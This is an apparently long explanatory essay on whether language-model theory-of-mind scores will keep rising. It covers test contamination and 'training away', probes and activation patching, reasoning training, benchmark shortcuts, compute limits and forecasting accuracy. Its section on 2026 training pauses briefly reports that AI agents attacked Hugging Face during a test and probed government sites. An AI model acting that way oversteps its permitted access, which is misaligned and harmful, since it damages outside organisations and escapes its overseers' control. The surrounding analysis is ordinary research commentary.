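We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should raise our confidence that a test-taker has theory of mind. Suppose we start at 50%, and a test-taker with theory of mind passes 90% of the time. If a child without it would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises our confidence to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or 95%. If a model without it would pass 60% of the time, a pass raises our confidence only to 60%. Ullman also recommends starting out strongly skeptical that models have theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. If we started at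 10%, a pass would raise our confidence in the model to just 14%. These numbers are invented, but a pass is weaker evidence for a model than for a child whenever the model could more easily pass without theory of mind.

The behaviourist reply is that observing what other people, animals or computers do is the only way to find out whether they think. Kosinski cites Alan Turing and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who both argued this. Turing added that we don't demand further proof from each other, but follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

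John Searle's Chinese Room is the classic objection. A person who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside believe the person understands them. Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but thinks the room is more like a single neuron than a neural network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room that does the same job. He argues that the replica should still count as understanding Chinese and having theory of mind, although no single room does. Theory of mind must then appear somewhere between one neuron and the full replica, and he asks whether current models have reached that point.

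This is a good argument that a machine could have theory of mind, which Ullman already accepts. But it gives little reason to think that matching answers is enough, because the replica also copies the brain's computation, neuron by neuron. Someone who requires the same computation (f′ = f) can accept that the replica has theory of mind and still doubt that the language model does.

Even a forecaster interested only in behaviour has a reason to care how a model gets its answers, because two systems that agree on every question asked so far can disagree on the next one. For someone talking to a model today, this may not matter, as Turing thought.

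### Training away

Scores can also rise because developers correct the failures that researchers publish. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". Someone shows that a model fails on a particular kind of story, the developer trains it on such stories, and it then passes without any change in its general method.

Training away is a special case of contamination. Hu and colleagues single it out because it can make a model appear to improve over time when a company keeps updating it under the same name. It also undermines the altered stories that researchers write to expose shortcuts, since each published failure could become training material. Ullman declined to publish a program that generates variations of his stories for this reason, and apologised in a footnote for probably having made future researchers' work harder.

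None of this shows how much training away has happened. Hu and colleagues describe it as a potential problem but don't measure it, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of closed models. Reasoning models solved most of De Haan and colleagues' new versions of Ullman's altered stories, so they can't have relied on his exact wording. But his kinds of alteration had been public for almost three years, and a developer could have trained a model on hundreds of similar stories.

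### How to tell a patch from a general gain

Suppose a model once failed the story about the transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and now passes it. The table shows what we would expect on further tests if developers had only trained it on similar stories, and what we would expect if its ability had improved generally.

| Test | Trained on similar stories | General improvement |
|---|---|---|
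| The published story | passes | passes |
| A new, private story with a transparent jar | probably passes | passes |
| The transparent bag in a dark room, where Sam can read only a glowing label | may still answer "popcorn" | answers "chocolate" |
| A game that can be won only by working out what another player sees | little or no gain | some gain |

Fresh private items rule out memorised answers, but not a patch that covers similar stories. They also stop being private once researchers send them to a company's servers. Hu and colleagues therefore say new items alone can't solve the problem, and recommend using openly available models that nobody can change after the test appears.

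Tests that require transfer to an unrelated format are harder to pass by patching. AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend, is designed to require such transfer. A system may learn from scenes in which a figure saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on the same principle in scenes where the figure can go through a hole in a barrier.

Kosinski's two types of task allow a weaker check of this kind. GPT-4 solved 90% of the stories about misleading labels and 60% of the stories about moved objects. The gap could mean that its method transferred only partly from one type to the other, or that the second type is harder for any method. Both types are well known, so a developer could have trained on them. Games and other tests that require a model to act are further from the usual format, though a model can fail them because it plans poorly.

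Matched controls can show when a model is relying on too simple a rule. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* used stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model then has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was right 87% of the time. But its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw went first or last, which suggests that it often just repeated the last colour. Three models with about 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

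### Can researchers read beliefs inside a model?

A more direct approach is to look at the model's computation. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict something about the story from these activations. If the probe does well on stories it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information.

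*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used false-belief stories to test whether beliefs can be decoded from a language model's internal activations. It paired each story with a statement and trained two probes for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. One probe predicted whether the statement was true according to the main character, and the other whether it was true according to a reader who knows everything. The probes could decode only the reader's view from some heads, but both views from others. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied the same method to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video, and found many heads from which a probe could decode the character's belief.

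Decoding a belief from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The story says who saw what, so almost any model that can read the story would have some trace of this in its activations. A probe trained to find that trace can succeed even if the model's later layers don't use it to produce an answer.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* gives a clear example, in which a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and then answers a question about either Anna's belief or reality. In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could tell with 100% accuracy from the activations at a colour word whether the word came from the belief or the reality. Yet the part of the activations that determined which colour the model named did not separate the two. A change to that part learned from belief questions affected answers about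 reality 87–95% as strongly as answers about belief, depending on the model. A researcher who used only the probe could have concluded that the model distinguishes belief from reality at the colour word, when it actually chooses between them elsewhere.

### Changing the activations

To find out what a model uses to reach an answer, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2024 study of story characters did this with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Shifting the models' activations in the directions the probes had found changed their performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes had not been trained on.

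*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in more detail. It studies three open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and gives its main results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". A second story puts Carla first and changes the drinks, so the right answer is "tea".

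The researchers then ran the first story again, but replaced the activations at the last token with those from the second story. The result depended on the layer:

- After layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. By then, the model had already retrieved the drink.
- Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

The model answered "beer", evidently because the activations from the middle layers carried something like "the first drink mentioned". Carla's drink is the first one in the second story, and the first drink in the first story is beer. So the model first works out where in the story the answer is and then looks up the word. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback, and found another when the story states that one character can see the other. When they replaced the activations for a sentence saying that she can't see the other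 character with those for a sentence saying that she can, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

The answer "beer" is good evidence of a systematic method, at least in simple stories with two characters, because a table of memorised answers would not produce it. But all 80 cases were ones the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not how often. They also don't show whether the model uses the same method in altered stories that models find difficult.

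The study of the blue and red cup found that models switch between belief and reality at the end of the question. The researchers copied a small part of the activations from a sentence describing someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never the colour from the other sentence. The copied activations evidently carried an instruction to report a belief, without specifying a colour.

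They also removed this part without replacing it, to check that the model normally relies on it. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size did not change its answers. Removing a separate part used for questions about reality reduced accuracy on those questions from 100% to 2%.

These experiments tell us more about f′, but they don't show that f′ = f, because neither study compared the models with people. The mechanism may not be specific to minds, either. A companion paper on the blue and red cup reports the same arrangement for fictional, counterfactual and past events, so models may use one general method to separate what is true from what isn't. Hu and colleagues caution that researchers who look inside a model still need a definition of theory of mind to decide which internal features would count. For forecasting, a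 method that works on new stories supports a projection whether or not people use the same one.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) tests for something between memorised answers and a general method. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. They then fully or partly replaced the internal representation of one agent's beliefs with another. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, which suggests that the networks had learned how predictions depend on beliefs instead of storing a separate answer for each case. Similar experiments with false-belief stories could vary how sure a character is.

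### Damaging the weights

Researchers can also change a model's weights, or parameters. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights that matter most for false-belief tasks. They estimated the importance of each weight from the average of its squared gradients:

importance of weight i = (1/n) · Σ gᵢ²

Here n is the number of training examples, and gᵢ measures how much the model's error on an example changes when weight i changes slightly. The researchers left unchanged the important weights that also mattered for ordinary text and set the other important ones to an average value, which altered roughly one weight in 100,000. They then tested the models on Kosinski's tasks. The average in the table includes the true-belief controls, while the last two columns cover only false-belief stories about misleading labels.

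| Model | Average before | Average after | False belief before | False belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 43.4% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.8% | 51.7% | 87.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% | 18.5% | 54.5% |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Changing random weights had no such effect. But Wu and colleagues tried about 25 amounts of damage for each model and reported the one that lowered the score most, which exaggerates the drops.

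Most of the models also became worse at repeating a text and at a general knowledge test, so the damage wasn't specific to theory of mind either. Wu and colleagues trace this to the way the models encode the position of each word. Jamba, which doesn't use that method, didn't get worse. False-belief stories depend on who did what and when, so a model that loses track of word positions will fail them for the same reason it fails to copy a sentence.

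The two Instruct models again show why controls matter. Damaging Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly tripled its score on false-belief stories about labels, but its score fell from 77% to 40% on the control in which someone tells the character what is really inside. The false-belief stories alone would have suggested a large improvement.

### Do the mechanisms develop as scores rise?

To explain a trend, researchers need to examine the same mechanism in weaker and stronger models. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on neural networks, did this with one small model, Pythia-1B, at different stages of its training. The system identified attention heads that help the model separate facts from beliefs attributed to people, then switched them off at each stage. The effect of switching them off changed as the model's ability changed, which links the rise in scores to a developing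 mechanism. The system also found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo.

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites another 2024 study in which probes decoded beliefs more accurately from larger models and from models trained to follow instructions. That fits the rise in test scores, but decoding can't show that the larger models make more use of those beliefs.

Outside researchers cannot run these experiments on the models whose scores rose most, because the experiments require access to a model's weights and OpenAI has not released those of GPT-4 or GPT-5. They could instead compare successive open models from one family. In each model, they could find the activations that control answers to ordinary false-belief stories, then change the same activations in new, altered stories. If this changed answers to both kinds of story in the newer model but only to the ordinary ones in the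 older model, the newer model would be using its method more generally, and its higher score would be unlikely to come from patches alone.

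## What has driven the gains, and could it run out?

Developers have made models larger, trained them to follow instructions and trained them to reason before they answer. Some may also have trained them on theory-of-mind stories. Outsiders can't separate the effects of these changes in GPT-4 or GPT-5, but experiments on smaller open models partly separate them. Separating them matters for a forecast because some of these changes can only happen once.

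### Size and instruction tuning

In spring 2023, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 language models with 73 schoolchildren in the Netherlands (*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2023). Four of the models were base models, which had only learned to predict text, and the other seven were instruction-tuned. Children aged 7 and 8 took first-order and second-order false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories test. Children aged 9 and 10 took the Imposing Memory test, which consists of true-or-false questions about nested mental states. On the false-belief tasks and Strange Stories, a correct answer earned one point and a good explanation earned up to two more.

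Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level. Only large instruction-tuned models came close or did better, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the rest. The base models fell short even though they were allowed to complete a sentence instead of answering a question and, on the false-belief tasks, were given the correct answer before they had to explain it.

Size alone was not enough. The base models davinci and BLOOM have about 175 billion parameters each, but they scored lower than the children. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, beat Google's much larger PaLM2 models on the harder strange stories. But instruction tuning didn't help every small model. The tuned version of Falcon-7B failed every second-order question, while the base version got some right.

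On some tests, reaching "child level" also took only a low score. The younger children averaged only 45% on the first-order task, partly because they had to type their explanations, and three base models scored higher. On second-order stories with completely new plots, even GPT-4 scored well below the children.

Van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that models learn most of their abilities from predicting text, and that instruction tuning teaches them to apply what they know. If so, most of the gain from instruction tuning was a one-time improvement that came when models began to answer the question they were asked. The same tests can't measure much further progress, because GPT-5 made only a single partial mistake when De Haan and colleagues repeated them for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

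### How reasoning training works

Reasoning models get their training from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning, and a program checks the final answers against a key. Training then makes the better answers more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the size of the adjustment depends on how an answer compares with the others:

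advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a model tries a question 16 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right four times, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If it is never right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

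This is one reason to think that such training mainly makes existing solutions easier to find. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reasoning models give right answers more efficiently but only to problems their base models could already solve. Yue and colleagues compared models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p:

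pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, a measure called pass@100. Training that raises its single-attempt score to 80% would look like a huge gain, although the model could already find the answer.

Two experiments on theory of mind fit this view. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on stories from the benchmark OpenToM. They then gave the original model the trained model's reasoning with the final answers removed. The original model's score rose from 46% to 75%, compared with 89% for the trained model, so it could use good reasoning that it rarely produced itself.

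In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini's score on fourth-order questions rose from 31% to more than 59% when it was given a trained model's reasoning to read. That reasoning may have given the answer away, although they reduced this risk by also deleting its concluding sentence.

The best evidence against the claim is that training can improve a model's answers to kinds of questions that the training didn't include. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model only on first-order questions, its score on second-order ones rose from 46% to 74%. This isn't decisive, because the original model might have solved the same second-order questions given enough attempts.

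De Haan and colleagues recommend measuring pass@k on theory-of-mind tests, but multiple-choice questions would make the result hard to interpret. A model guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so researchers would need open-ended questions.

If the claim is right, reasoning training can only make a model reliable at what its base model can sometimes do, and gains beyond that would need better base models. The reasoning curve in Ge and colleagues' stacked S-curves would then level off unless the base curve kept rising.

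### Stories written to defeat models

Developers can also train models directly on theory-of-mind stories. Fine-tuning on older benchmarks tended to teach models the structure of those particular stories, so Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a system called ExploreToM to generate more varied ones:

1. A language model suggests characters, rooms, objects and topics of conversation that plausibly go together.
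2. A program combines them into a plot from a fixed list of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. After each action, it updates a record of what everyone knows and what they think others know. Someone may watch in secret or be distracted without the others noticing.
3. The program writes questions and takes the answers from its record.
4. A search algorithm looks for plots on which a chosen model does badly.
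5. A language model can then rewrite the plot as a more natural story.

The search gives each unfinished plot a score, and extends the plots with the lowest scores first:

f = g + h

Here g is the share of questions about the plot that the model answers correctly. The second term, h, is a penalty of at most 0.1, which is larger when fewer continuations would meet the user's requirements, such as the number of characters. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions about one plot correctly and 70% about another, and half of each plot's continuations meet the requirements. The scores are then 0.45 and 0.75, so the program extends the first plot, which has the lower score.

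The headline accuracies were as low as 0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 9% for GPT-4o. Each is that model's worst result among 18 types of plot, on stories selected because the model failed them. On a random sample of the questions generated against each model, Llama scored 57% and GPT-4o 61%. A person who checked 100 questions agreed with 99 of the official answers, so errors in the answer key can't explain the low scores.

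Poor tracking of facts explains some of the errors. About half of the questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, so a model only has to follow events to answer them. GPT-4o scored 37% on these questions and 58% on those where the answer depends on the character.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM examples had very different effects on five other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
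|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (F1 score) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Sclar and colleagues think the model didn't improve on FANToM because the test's conversations can run to more than 1,000 tokens, while the training examples had at most 300. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem solving, fell from 69% to 67%.

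Stories must also require theory of mind to teach it, and most don't. In at least 78% of the plots that Sclar and colleagues generated at random, all the characters had the same relevant beliefs. Models trained on a higher share of plots in which beliefs differed did better on ToMi. More ordinary text may therefore add little, but developers can generate as many suitable stories as they want.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

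It matters more whether such training improves theory of mind or only performance on similar stories. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. The table compares two of their models with three that Zhong and colleagues trained from the same starting model.

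| Training | Score on the trained benchmark | Score on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, reinforcement learning | 44.4% → 82.9% | OpenToM: 59.2% → 59.9% |
| FANToM, reinforcement learning | 27.0% → 91.5% | OpenToM: 59.2% → 59.9% |
| ExploreToM, reinforcement learning | 62.0% → 94.3% | Hi-ToM: 43.6% → 35.3% |
| OpenToM, reinforcement learning | 46.4% → 89.1% | ToMATO: 67.5% → 70.4% |
| OpenToM, supervised fine-tuning | 46.4% → 83.1% | ToMATO: 67.5% → 56.8% |

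All five models improved greatly on the benchmark they were trained on, but none gained more than three points on the other. The largest transfer in the study by Zhong and colleagues came from reinforcement learning on OpenToM, which raised the ExploreToM score from 62% to 71%.

Sarangi and Salam noticed that their Hi-ToM model did better on harder questions. It scored 73% on first-order questions and 94% on fourth-order ones, although its training had included no fourth-order questions. A model that worked through each person's beliefs should do worse on longer chains of beliefs.

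Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason. Hi-ToM includes questions such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" The answer is nearly always where the beans were when Nathan left, whatever Emma and Jack know. Answering by this rule gets 95% of all Hi-ToM questions right, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones.

They then asked a language model to look for similar rules in eight benchmarks. They accepted a rule if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether superficial features such as an option's length gave away the answer. ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM had shortcuts, while OpenToM, ToMATO and two benchmarks with video did not. All three benchmarks that Sarangi and Salam trained on had shortcuts.

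Shortcuts also help to explain surprising results from Lu and colleagues, who trained models of several sizes on Hi-ToM-style stories and ExploreToM. Reinforcement learning raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on fourth-order questions from 24% to 86%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model doubled its Hi-ToM score while its written reasoning became 88% shorter. Supervised fine-tuning, which involved no written reasoning, often did as well as reinforcement learning or better. But on benchmarks without known shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning, especially on second-order questions.

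These benchmarks could still contain shortcuts that the audit missed, so Zhong and colleagues also changed details in the stories so that the right answer changed, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, these changes lowered accuracy by 8 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reasoning training evidently made the model more sensitive to details in the stories, but not fully sensitive.

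Sclar and colleagues found that training on ExploreToM nearly doubled a model's score on Hi-ToM, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that it lowered another model's score. The two groups also used different training procedures, but the contradiction remains unexplained. Either way, the largest gains from ExploreToM were on ToMi and Hi-ToM, which both contain shortcuts, so those gains are weak evidence of better theory of mind.

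### Do reasoning models gain as much as in mathematics?

Developers have far more problems with checkable answers in mathematics and coding than in social reasoning. A mathematics problem usually has one answer that a program can check. Some social reasoning questions do too, such as where Sally will look for her marble in a false-belief test, but often nobody can say for certain why a friend went quiet at dinner. It isn't obvious that skills learned from mathematics and coding carry over to social reasoning.

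*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three benchmarks. The cleanest comparison uses Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have the same weights whether reasoning is switched on or off. The models in the other two pairs differ in more than reasoning. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

| Models | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
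|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |

In every pair, reasoning raised scores on ToMBench and lowered them on ToMATO, mostly by a few points. On Hi-ToM, it raised scores in some pairs and lowered them in others. By contrast, R1 is clearly better than V3 at mathematics and coding.

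More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning because a model can't check its intermediate steps as it can in mathematics, and so replaces good first answers with worse ones.

Some of the harm may come from the experiment's limit on output length. Models that allowed a limit were held to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would cut them off. When Qwen3-8B was made to stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%. That fits the paper's explanation, but we would also expect it if many of the original attempts had run out of space before giving an answer.

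The answer options also seem to affect scores. Without them, R1's score on Hi-ToM rose from 55% to 69%, while Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off did slightly worse. In one example, a reasoning model searched for a justification for each option instead of following the story.

These results are consistent with the gains that Zhong and colleagues reported, because Zhong's team trained its model on theory-of-mind questions. Gong and colleagues tested general reasoning models, whose training probably included much more mathematics and code. Theory-of-mind training doesn't seem to improve mathematics either, since Lu and colleagues' training left their models' mathematics scores unchanged. Progress on mathematics benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to future theory-of-mind scores, unless developers also train models on social questions.

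### Money, power, chips and text

The remaining drivers are the general inputs that developers use to build larger models and train them for longer. Spending is growing too fast to keep up the same rate until 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 was 77% higher than in 2025. At that rate it would reach about $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of the annual output of the US economy. Spending is only a rough guide to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because it also pays for running models for customers and because newer chips do more calculations per dollar.

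Power could also become a limit before 2030. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest operating site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A site with ten times that capacity would need the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread training over several sites, but they still have to find the electricity.

Chip supply was still expanding in mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* reports that revenue grew 106% in a year, though revenue depends on prices as well as the number of chips sold.

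The stock of human-written text may run out first, possibly between 2026 and 2032, according to an estimate that de Haan and colleagues cite. A shortage would mainly affect the training of base models, because models generate their own text during reinforcement learning and systems like ExploreToM can generate new stories. But if reasoning training can't take a model beyond what its base model can do, the shortage would eventually limit the gains from reasoning training too.

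Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this will matter. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. The companies are investing in the expectation that there won't be an early slowdown. Amazon has raised its 2026 spending plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported in July. A large budget doesn't guarantee that the power and chips will be available, though better training methods could make up for some of the shortfall.

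### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, safety incidents slowed training before any of these limits did. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments.

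In September, OpenAI went further and paused training of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

A pause of a few weeks delays later results by the same amount, which is too little to see in a series with one or two new models a year. An open-ended pause could slow the trend. These pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning and agents that use tools, so they would probably slow progress on games and simulated households more than on short false-belief stories.

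### How a slowdown would show up in scores

A slowdown in inputs would look very different on different tests. Suppose each generation of models used to gain two units of ability on the scale from the earlier examples, and the next gains only one.

| Test | Current score | Next score, normal growth | Next score, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly saturated | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Middle of the range | 50% | 88% | 73% |
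| Far too hard | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The slowdown reduces the gain by 15 points in the middle of the range, which would be easy to detect on a test with a few hundred questions. On the nearly saturated test, the reduction is only half a point, too little to notice.

A score can also keep rising after general inputs have stopped growing. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using only 3,200 examples and four graphics processors, and it scored 84.5% on Hi-ToM, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Researchers would therefore need an unsaturated test that developers hadn't trained on to detect a slowdown in theory of mind.

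## How should such a trend be forecast and the forecast checked?

No known forecast of a theory-of-mind score has been checked against the actual result. Most graded forecasts of benchmark scores are about coding and mathematics, and forecasters have predicted both too much progress and too little.

### How well have forecasters done?

The AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the best scores that models would reach by the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

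| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts missed by an average of 0.5 in log-odds. A forecast of no change would have missed by 1.4, so the forecasters knew something about the pace of progress. They expected very fast progress but still underestimated the gains on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch suggests that some forecasters didn't extrapolate earlier scores, and that others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on such a test.

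The forecasters predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch doubts that faulty questions held scores down, but OpenAI's audit implies that a model writing correct repairs every time could have scored only about 84%, which is below the median forecast.

A panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute was much too cautious about a harder coding test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, as experts had on three earlier benchmarks.

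A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because the question they were asked counts the best score on any set, but this one result is too imprecise to show how far they underestimated the models.

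The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It describes AI progress month by month until the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

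The overall grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. Averaging over categories gives 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, put progress only about a month behind the scenario.

The grade of 65% may also be out of date. Company valuations had grown at 44% of the predicted speed when the group graded them, but a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, says they are about on trend again. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, the group says the grade is arguably too harsh. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which made later progress look further behind.

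Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities in general have also moved both earlier and later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But in late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but a shift of about 37 years in six years shows how unreliable the 2020 median was.

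It isn't clear whose forecasts to trust instead. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI soon were about as accurate as those who expected it later. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares specialists with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. On 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well overall.

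### Strengths and gaps of trend extrapolation

An April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues for the research organisation RAND covers extrapolation, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

The review gives three reasons to take trend lines seriously: they rest on observed data, similar methods have worked reasonably well for computer chips, and several independent trends can be checked against each other. The third reason applies least to theory of mind, because there are few long data series and the existing tests often rank models differently.

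A trend line's main weakness is that it assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. It also doesn't show how a score relates to the ability the test is meant to measure, and that relationship can change once developers start training models to do well on the test. Sarma and colleagues add that independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the most influential forecasting models or find errors in them.

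In one set of ratings, trends in computing power and investment are highly robust signals and specific predicted dates are weak ones. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts. A steady trend in computing power is therefore useful for checking a forecast of theory-of-mind scores, but the forecast can't be derived from it.

### A procedure

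These steps address the errors above and the problems with short series described earlier.

1. **Name the quantity.** A forecast can concern a score on one test, scores on a family of tests, or an ability. Small differences in wording matter a great deal. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116.

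2. **Choose a scale without a near ceiling.** This can mean converting percentages to log-odds, using harder questions, or both. It also means finding out what the highest possible score is. Some people in the AI Digest's survey predicted more than 1.82 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, although that was its estimated maximum.

3. **Hold out the latest models.** Pick a cut-off date, fit the trend to the models released before it, and predict the later ones. The split has to be by date. When Ho and colleagues related their capability scale to METR's time horizons, they held back about 40% of the models, but chose them at random. That checks whether the relationship holds for other models from the same period, not whether it will hold for future ones.

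4. **Compare several curves and a no-change baseline.** The single S-curve fitted to METR's data failed within two weeks, despite its close fit to past results. A curve that can't predict the held-out models better than "same as the last model" has no claim to predict the next ones.

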